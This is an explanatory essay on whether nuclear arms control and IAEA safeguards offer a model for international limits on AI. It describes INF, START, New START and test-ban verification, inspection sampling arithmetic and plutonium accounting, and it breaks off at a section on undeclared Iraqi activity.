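# Nuclear Arms Control as a Model for AI, and What Campaigns Such as ICAN Can Verify

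## What is arms control, and why is it proposed as a model for AI?

Arms control is an arrangement in which rival states agree to limit their weapons or military activity. It took its modern form during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated treaties on nuclear tests, missiles and warheads, and worked out ways to check each other's compliance. The two governments did not trust each other, and both kept their nuclear arsenals. Since about 2023, many researchers, politicians and heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have proposed that history as a model for international limits on AI.

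The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 comes up often in the AI debate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation aims to stop weapons spreading to states that lack them. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five states count as nuclear powers, and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and opens its civil nuclear industry to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Disarmament means getting rid of the weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, bans its members from having any, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. These categories overlap a little in practice. The INF Treaty removed a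 whole class of missiles, but it still counts as arms control because both sides stayed armed and remained rivals.

Much of the pressure for the TPNW came from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. ICAN campaigns and publishes research. It has no right to enter weapons sites or see governments' secret records, although people sometimes describe it as an auditor of the nuclear powers.

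Campaigning means pressing governments to adopt a rule. Public monitoring means tracking whether they keep it, using open sources, interviews and official reports. Inspection requires a right of access to sites, records or equipment, which a state has to grant. Verification is the broader term for gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and it includes the use of spy satellites and earthquake sensors as well as inspectors. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the means of verifying it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention supports their claim, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union kept running a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

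### Checks inside a state and checks between states

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes nuclear verification as two practices with different purposes. Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who come from nuclear policy, object that people writing about AI tend to treat it as one thing.

The IAEA inspects civil nuclear activity inside a state to detect in good time if anyone diverts enough nuclear material from power stations or laboratories to make a weapon. A state breaks the rules by refusing the agency's safeguards or being found in violation of them. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification. The label is slightly confusing because the inspectors are foreign, but it refers to the domestic activity they inspect.

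In arms control verification, states that have agreed on limits each judge whether the others are complying. Panda and McKeon stress that verification has no general form. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had extremely intrusive access, whereas the sensor network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely at a distance. The Stimson Center notes that the slogan for the Americans and Soviets was "trust but verify", while for international inspectors it is "never trust, just verify".

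The difference matters to anyone designing an AI agreement. Suppose governments decide that nobody may build an AI system above a certain size. An agency modelled on the IAEA would keep accounts of the relevant computer chips in every member country and look for data centres doing undeclared work. Under a treaty modelled on the INF Treaty, the United States and China would set a limit for themselves and monitor each other. The agency would need nearly every country to join, while the treaty would need only two signatures, from the governments with the most to lose if the other cheats. According to Panda and McKeon, people who draw on the nuclear record often switch between the two models without saying so.

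### What there would be to limit

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Engineers produce it in a training run, in which computers process an enormous amount of data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's output. For the most advanced models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who has the finished file can copy it.

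Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run.

In most versions of the nuclear comparison, compute takes the place of uranium, because chips are physical objects and few firms can make the best ones. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe a supply chain in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single firm, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Model weights fit the comparison badly because, unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen set of weights can be copied a thousand times within a day.

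### Who makes the comparison, and for what

Some people compare AI to nuclear weapons mainly to raise the alarm. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the bomb. Others point to the IAEA as a model, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalled, UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a candidate to succeed Guterres joined them in September 2026.

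The same history also appeals to people who want to develop AI faster. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* gives examples from Washington: a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and the US energy secretary called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and argued that developers should be able to slow down together if they had to. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, highlights the passage on verification, where Anthropic cites the INF Treaty as proof that rivals can build a system of checks for a complex technology, but adds that such systems took decades and that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Goldstein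 complains that the word "China" never appears. A related oddity is that the proposal has AI developers verifying that other developers around the world have stopped. Neither the INF Treaty, under which two governments checked weapons that they themselves owned, nor the IAEA is much of a precedent for companies checking each other across borders.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, appeared a month later. At publication it had been signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for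 slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

That is a request for a brake pedal, and many people read it as a request to brake. CNN ran its report, by Gold (2026), under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* in AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* is more accurate on this point: the signatories want the ability to slow down and do not call for a stop or a pause. Some of them doubt that anyone should ever use it. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, and signed because a plan beats a panicked response to a crisis. (Amodei, Altman and Musk did call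 for slower development that September, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, but that was a separate appeal.)

The statement does not mention nuclear weapons, although one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compares AI that improves AI to a runaway chain reaction in an accompanying comment. It is relevant here because it describes the kind of problem that arms control exists to address, in which two rivals would each prefer to slow down but keep going because each fears the other will not.

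### Does the comparison hold?

Horowitz and Kahn, writing in the online magazine AI Frontiers, think nuclear arms control is a poor model for AI for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, and most of its uses will be commercial. Second, it has no input that a group of states can keep to itself. Smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Third, getting even a crude nuclear bomb changes a state's position in the world, whereas a slightly better AI model gives a state only a slight advantage. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

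The point about inputs is a good one against non-proliferation, described there as an export cartel, because a cartel is no use if outsiders can get the goods elsewhere. It is a much weaker objection to arms control between equals. The INF Treaty limited what two governments did with a technology they both already had, so it could work even though the Soviet Union had plenty of uranium. Cheap and widespread AI would still be a problem for a deal of this kind, since two signatories would account for less and less of the danger.

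Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception to their argument about strategic value. A breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its owner a lasting lead, and having it or not would then matter a great deal. In June 2025 they set this possibility aside as ambiguous and unproven. If the companies are right that they are now close to automating AI research, this exception is the case that worries Anthropic and the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories.

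Panda makes a different complaint in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, written with the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche and carried in Russian by the news site Minval. They argue that admirers of the nuclear order give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Israeli aircraft destroyed the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the weapon badly enough and got it. Panda and LaRoche also think the absence of nuclear war owes a good deal to luck, since a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban missile crisis.

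In 1963 President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and there are nine today. Nobody can know how much of that gap the NPT explains, because we can't rerun the period without it. But the factors listed in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) suggest that inspection worked alongside alliances, threats and money, so copying only the inspectors would copy only part of the system. The paper adds that states built and still control nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political will. It concludes that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks.

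The fullest defence of the comparison is Hatz's (2025) survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Their subjects range from the first years after the discovery of fission to the safety regulation of power plants. Hatz accepts the usual differences between nuclear technology and AI but argues that they matter less than critics suppose, because most of these scholars are not looking for a template to copy. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in adapting mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Some look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected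 as a way of locking in the American lead. Others cite the boldness of those early plans to get a hearing for ambitious AI proposals now.

This is convincing as an account of how scholars use the analogy, but it is weaker evidence that the analogy is useful. Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear record for insights into AI and made recommendations, which tilts the sample of 43 works towards people who had already found the record useful.

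Other defenders argue more narrowly that verification methods can transfer to AI even where the strategic situation does not. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that the difficulty of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments focus on chips and develop the techniques in advance. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from nuclear arms control. For two decades, American inspectors sat outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left a plant in Utah. These inspections did not depend on any particular view of deterrence. The equivalent for computers might be a technique described in Lawfare, in which one side runs an agreed program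 on its own secret data and the other can confirm the result without seeing the data.

Better inspection technology would not answer critics who object to limits on AI as such, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

Even people who want an agreement disagree about what stands in the way. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* credits the nuclear agreements largely to technology, arguing that adversaries could not trust each other's promises until there were tools to count warheads. Panda and McKeon accept that the available tools set limits, but they think the main obstacles were political, both at home and abroad. The missile factory supports their view, because X-ray machines were already old in 1987 when the Soviet government became willing to let foreigners stand at the gate. Panda and McKeon still want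 the technical work on AI to start now, even if the political prospects look poor, so that the tools are ready if a government changes its mind.

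## How did the nuclear powers check each other's missiles and warheads?

Until the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles almost entirely from a distance. Their 1972 agreements limited missile launchers and missile defences, and each government monitored the other with national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Baker recounts that Soviet negotiators refused inspections because they feared espionage. However, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, which in effect permitted spying from above.

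The SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the INF Treaty abolished, travelled by road in a sealed canister on a truck. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show what is inside a canister, so checking that the SS-20s were gone would require inspectors on the ground.

### Inspections under the INF Treaty

Each side began by giving the other a list of its missiles, with their dimensions and locations. The Soviet list covered 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and the American list covered 31 in the United States and Western Europe. From 1 July 1988, teams of up to ten inspectors had 60 days to visit the sites and check the lists. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), an official history of the American inspection agency, reports that military flights ran almost daily that summer and that fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 staff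 were sometimes left in Washington.

Baker explains why it helps to start by asking a government for a list of its missiles, even if that government is suspected of cheating. If the list gives the number at each base, a rival can expose a lie by visiting one base, whereas proving a total false requires knowing about most of the bases.

After these first visits, inspectors watched crews destroy the missiles and came back to confirm that the bases had closed. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. The host had nine hours to get the team to the site, and the team could stay for up to 24 hours. Escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout, and both team leaders signed a report at the end. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years, according to the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012).

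Inspectors could visit only the places the treaty opened to them. Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, said the system was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". If the Soviet Union had hidden missiles in an undeclared warehouse, the United States would have had to rely on satellites and spies to find them.

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people near the Urals, was hard to check because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike. Their canisters were similar in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. One of the few measurable differences was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

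The treaty let the United States station up to 30 people outside the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. When a railcar big enough to hold a banned missile came out, they measured it and could pass it through an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. The plant's managers could not know in advance which missile the Americans would choose, so hiding a banned missile in any canister risked discovery.

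The scanner caused the worst dispute of the treaty's early years. According to the official history (copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists), the Americans asked to scan a railcar on 1 March 1990, and the Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted the operating procedures. The railcar sat in a shed for more than a week while the Americans watched it. On 9 March, Soviet officials said it was leaving. The Americans took photographs and had the canister opened, but two more missiles left that day with only a manual inspection. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, in what the Los Angeles Times (1990) called probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of the month.

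The treaty had included the right to use the scanner from the start, but putting that right into practice took nearly two years and the involvement of a foreign minister. In the meantime, inspectors had tape measures and the right to open a canister, so they always had some way to check.

Daily life there was mostly dull. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in 1991, described 12-hour shifts in a small metal building and a compound of about two and a half acres. Anyone who wanted to leave the compound had to ask 24 hours ahead, and the Russians often refused.

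Soviet inspectors did the same monitoring at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They had less to look for, since the plant had stopped making those motors in 1987 and the United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The United States opened the plant so that the monitoring would be reciprocal. The right to this kind of monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, but *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US defence agency DTRA, notes that START did not allow X-ray imaging. New START dropped permanent factory monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and the Americans learned little from it.

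### Telling one warhead from three

Monitoring the factory did not cover missiles that had already left it. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that an SS-20 might be hidden in an SS-25 canister already mounted on its launcher. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call the two missiles externally identical. This is a slight overstatement, but they were hard to tell apart from the outside once the canister was shut.

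The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out how inspectors used this:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured real missiles of both types at two Soviet bases, with Soviet escorts confirming the readings. These became the benchmarks.
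2. At a converted base, inspectors set up their detector outside each canister and took a reading while the hosts watched. Both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading came within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If it did not, the hosts had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings showed, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

A 50 per cent margin was accurate enough because the inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three, and such a crude measurement gave away little about how the warhead worked. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in later designs for checking warheads, where a very tight range can reveal secrets and a loose one makes it easier to cheat with other radioactive material. The random opening in step 4 gave some protection against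 that kind of cheating.

*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes that this was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons. The other checks covered missiles, launchers and buildings.

### Keeping count under New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed (roughly, ready to launch) long-range warheads each. Checking a limit is harder than checking a ban. A single SS-20 found after 1991 would have been a violation, but New START allowed each side hundreds of missiles, so each had to check whether the other had too many missiles or had put too many warheads on them.

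The two governments kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and updated it every six months. Between updates they notified each other of changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 1,800 notifications in the first year, including one each time a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier that inspectors could check.

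The database, notifications, identifying numbers and inspections depend on each other. Suppose the database places a certain missile at a repair depot, but an inspector finds its number on a missile at an operational base. Either the missile's owner forgot to send a notification or it is cheating, and the other side can ask which. Without the numbers, the inspector could not have known that this missile was supposed to be at the depot. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* adds that spare missiles had to stay at specified facilities away from the bases where they could be deployed, which reduced worries about secret stocks.

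Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. According to the US State Department (2010), these were ten "Type One" inspections at sites with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at sites with only non-deployed ones. On a Type One inspection of a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could first put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without studying their shape. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could test the claim with a neutron detector. Sandia Lab News traces this equipment back to the detectors built for the SS-20 problem, although the purpose had changed. Hamel (2018) writes in *Next-Generation Arms-Control Agreements Based on Emerging Radiation Detection Technologies* that New START used the detectors for "absence measurements only".

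The two sides also held exhibitions, in which one displayed a weapon so that the other could learn its features or confirm a change. In the first year the United States showed Russian officials the B-2A stealth bomber and let them confirm that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them, except for weather shelters and customary concealment at missile bases.

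Each side also agreed to share flight-test data from up to five missile launches a year. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that this was not needed to confirm compliance with the treaty. Some senators wanted it because the previous treaty had included it.

Critics could point out that START had allowed 28 inspections a year, but Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American officer, said that New START provided almost twice as many inspections per facility. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, New START covered 35 Russian sites, while START had covered 70 across four former Soviet countries. By a plain count, annual inspections per site rose only from 0.4 to about 0.5. Mullen's "almost twice" works if each Type One visit counts as two inspections, which brings New START's total to 28 as well. This is partly justified, because the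 Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One visit combined two inspections that START had kept separate. However, each combined visit still covered only one base.

The system depended on both governments continuing to take part. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Russia has failed to facilitate inspections as required since 2022, and in 2023 it stopped providing the required data and notifications. New START expired in February 2026.

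Neither treaty counted warheads in storage. Mayhew and colleagues explain that negotiators worried mainly about a surprise attack, in which stored warheads would be no use. Laboratories have since developed ways to confirm that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design, but no treaty has used them yet.

### Listening for nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a missile, because the shock travels through the earth and can reach instruments in other countries. Test bans have therefore relied on monitoring from a distance far more than missile treaties have. In 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need, they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and used their own equipment to check compliance.

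The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but its International Monitoring System has been operating anyway, with about 300 stations around the world. They use four methods:

- Seismic stations pick up waves in the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans.
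- Infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive traces.

The stations send their readings to a data centre, which passes the raw data and its analysis to member states. Analysts locate an explosion as they would an earthquake, by comparing when the waves reached different stations. When a station detects radioactive traces, they run a model of the world's winds backwards to see where the air came from. The waves give the time and place of the explosion, and the radioactive material can show that it was nuclear.

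According to Baker, the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. That is good evidence that it works, but North Korea announced its tests, and a very small explosion that a government tried to conceal would be harder to detect. Governments and some private groups also have their own sensors. In 1986, for example, a private group of American scientists set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

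If the treaty were in force, inspectors could also visit the site of a suspicious event to take samples and drill, provided that at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved. For now, the network can show that something happened at a certain spot, but a government that denies it can refuse to let inspectors in.

### What chance of getting caught is enough?

Inspectors rarely have the time or the right to look everywhere, so they visit a sample of sites. Suppose a country declares 50 sites and hides a violation at 5 of them, and inspectors choose 10 sites at random. There are C(50,10) ways to choose 10 sites from 50, which is about 10.3 billion. Of these, C(45,10), or about 3.2 billion, include only the 45 innocent sites. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

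1 − C(45,10)/C(50,10) ≈ 0.69,

or 69 per cent. With 18 inspections instead of 10, it rises to 90 per cent. A second year of 10 random inspections also brings it to 90 per cent, if the violations stay where they are. But if only one site is guilty, 10 inspections have just a 20 per cent chance of finding it.

The calculation assumes that the violation is at a declared site and that inspectors will recognise it when they see it. Even inspecting all 50 declared sites would miss a violation somewhere else. But real inspectors need not choose sites at random. If a satellite has photographed unusual traffic at one base, they can go there first.

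The usual American test of whether 69 per cent is good enough comes from Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan. He told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Verification can meet this test without catching every violation. A few extra missiles at one base would hardly change the balance between two countries with more than a thousand deployed warheads each, so a 20 per cent chance of finding them might be tolerable. Cheating large enough to change the balance would probably involve many sites, and random inspection works well in that case.

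The words "in time" matter as much as "significant". A 90 per cent chance of detection within two years is reassuring if a hidden force takes five years to build, but of little use if it takes six months.

Mayhew and colleagues say that each government decides for itself what counts as a significant violation and what chance of detecting one is acceptable, and that the sides then negotiate something workable. They call the result "sufficient confidence" and describe it as a political standard, which they expect to get stricter as arsenals shrink. Cheating by 10 per cent matters much less when each side has 4,000 warheads than when each has 100, and in a world with no nuclear weapons, one or two hidden warheads could be decisive.

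Inspections can be somewhat less reliable and still deter cheating. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START talks, told senators that each side would know the other had a good chance of uncovering discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. A government that expects serious consequences if caught may not want to gamble on the 31 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one that expects only a diplomatic protest might.

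Governments sometimes accept very little verification. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian long-range warheads, had no verification provisions of its own and relied on START's until they expired. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance after that, but they expected Russia to comply because a larger arsenal would cost too much.

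### Who inspects, and how well it has worked

Under the missile treaties, each side inspected the other, which is one of many ways to check compliance. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

| | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
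|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms that use an institution's inspectors | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses against interfering with satellites and other national technical means | 10 | 0 |
| Clauses against hiding things from them | 7 | 0 |

In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a mostly practical explanation. Two countries can arrange to visit each other, but a hundred can't all inspect one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as national ones.

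I would not lean too hard on the percentages.

The bilateral figures come largely from treaties between Washington and Moscow, several of which reused the same clauses, so the 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence about pairs of countries in general than about those two.

Inspections by institutions are not necessarily tougher. Working from the same database, Wan and colleagues scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. Multilateral agreements had weaker verification than bilateral ones, even for equally dangerous weapons. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so the decimals mean little. The researchers plausibly attribute the difference to the two superpowers having equal reason to demand access and equal ability to insist on it.

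Baker's favourable 2023 assessment found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, including the test-ban network and the inspections under the INF Treaty, START and New START. But Baker cautions that neither superpower is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught it. A perfectly hidden violation would also be absent from the record. Baker doubts that there have been many, because governments usually want rivals to know about their nuclear weapons, and old secrets tend to come out when leaders change.

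Baker finds only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the three missile treaties. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the dispute ended with the American withdrawal from the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate here, and gives most of the credit to national technical means. Inspectors could not have helped much, because their right to visit Russian sites under the treaty had expired in 2001.

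## How does the International Atomic Energy Agency check civil nuclear material?

The IAEA's inspectors have to track material that may be powder in a can, liquid in a pipe or rods in a reactor. Enough plutonium metal for a bomb takes up less than half a litre, whereas inspectors under the missile treaties counted objects as long as a bus.

The agency's checks are called safeguards. For NPT members without nuclear weapons, they cover all nuclear material in peaceful use. The five recognised nuclear powers only volunteer a list of civil facilities, and the agency chooses which of those to inspect.

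### Declaring, measuring and watching

A government starts by telling the agency how each nuclear facility will be laid out, what material it will hold and how the material will move through it. It must send the first details as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors later visit to confirm that the finished plant matches the government's description, since an undeclared pipe or door could be used to remove material.

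The plant's operator records all nuclear material that arrives or leaves and takes stock periodically. The government reports the figures to the agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, count items, and measure some of them with radiation detectors. They also send small samples to a laboratory.

Inspectors use cameras and seals to monitor nuclear material between visits. If they sealed a container in March and the seal is intact in June, they don't need to measure the contents again. Some detectors run unattended, for example to count fuel bundles as they leave a reactor. These detectors can send their readings to the agency's headquarters in Vienna if the government agrees.

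Inspectors also wipe surfaces with very clean cloths. Handling uranium or plutonium leaves particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and a laboratory can analyse them one at a time to tell what kind of material was there. The method is so sensitive that inspectors may have to wipe their own hands and clothes before entering, to show that they did not bring the particles in themselves.

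### How much is a bomb's worth, and how soon must inspectors notice?

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity". The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency's timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden removal of that amount. The goals below come from the glossary's 2001 edition and apply to countries where the agency has not ruled out hidden nuclear work.

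| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

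The first two rows show that a government could remove plutonium metal the day after an inspection and finish making bomb parts before the inspectors came back. The estimates assume that it has already built and tested everything else it needs, which would be hard to do unnoticed, but the goal still allows more time than the agency estimates the work would take.

Some critics think the quantities are also too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* uses estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a bomb needs 1 to 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the designer's skill and the size of the explosion. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg. If the critics are right, a country could take enough plutonium for a bomb without reaching the amount that inspections are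 designed to detect.

The significant quantity also determines how many items inspectors check. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Taking 8 kg means emptying at least four cans. The agency's formula for the number of cans to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of cans, D is the number that would have to be emptied, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the agency is willing to accept. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1 and inspectors must check 88 cans. For a 50 per cent chance, 32 are enough.

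A more careful government would take 40 grams from every can. Each can would then be short by only 2 per cent, which a quick reading with a hand-held detector might not reveal. Inspectors therefore check many items roughly and measure a few very precisely.

### Why the books never quite balance

For each part of a plant, the agency calculates the "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

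At an ordinary power station, no nuclear material should be unaccounted for. Fuel arrives in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, and a missing one has to be explained. A reprocessing plant can't account for its material as exactly, because it dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Some of the material sticks to pipes, some goes out with the waste, and every measurement has a small error.

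A plant might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg (roughly what Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate in a year), ship 7,900 kg and measure 590 kg at the end. By its records, it should have 600 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. That is more than a significant quantity, but it may only be measurement error. For such a plant, the IAEA expects the balance to be uncertain by about 1 per cent of the plutonium handled, which here is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

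The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, so we can calculate what inspectors could detect from the accounts alone. If errors follow a normal distribution and the agency accepts a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm, it would raise the alarm only when more than about 186 kg were unaccounted for. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. The chance would reach 90 per cent only if they took about 289 kg, enough for 36 bombs by the agency's measure.

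Balancing the accounts more often makes sudden thefts easier to detect. With monthly accounts and the same 1 per cent error, the uncertainty falls to under 7 kg, and the chance of noticing 8 kg taken in a single month rises to about 13 per cent. But a government could spread the theft over the year. Repeating the measurement also does not remove a consistent error, such as that of a scale that always reads slightly high.

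Whoever takes the plutonium must also get it out of the building. Doorways can have radiation monitors, and cameras cover the places where material could leave. The 2001 glossary calls accounting the measure of fundamental importance and treats cameras and seals as complementary, but at a plant this size inspectors have to rely heavily on them. It is hard to say how much assurance they add, because there is no formula like the one above for the chance of defeating a camera.

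The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that governments should forbid large commercial fuel production plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurances that they would detect any significant diversion. That would seriously restrict a legal industry, but the calculations support the critics, at least on material accounting.

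### Iraq and the problem of what nobody declared

All of these checks test whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the material a government has listed is where it is supposed to be. A declaration must also be complete, with nothing left off the list.

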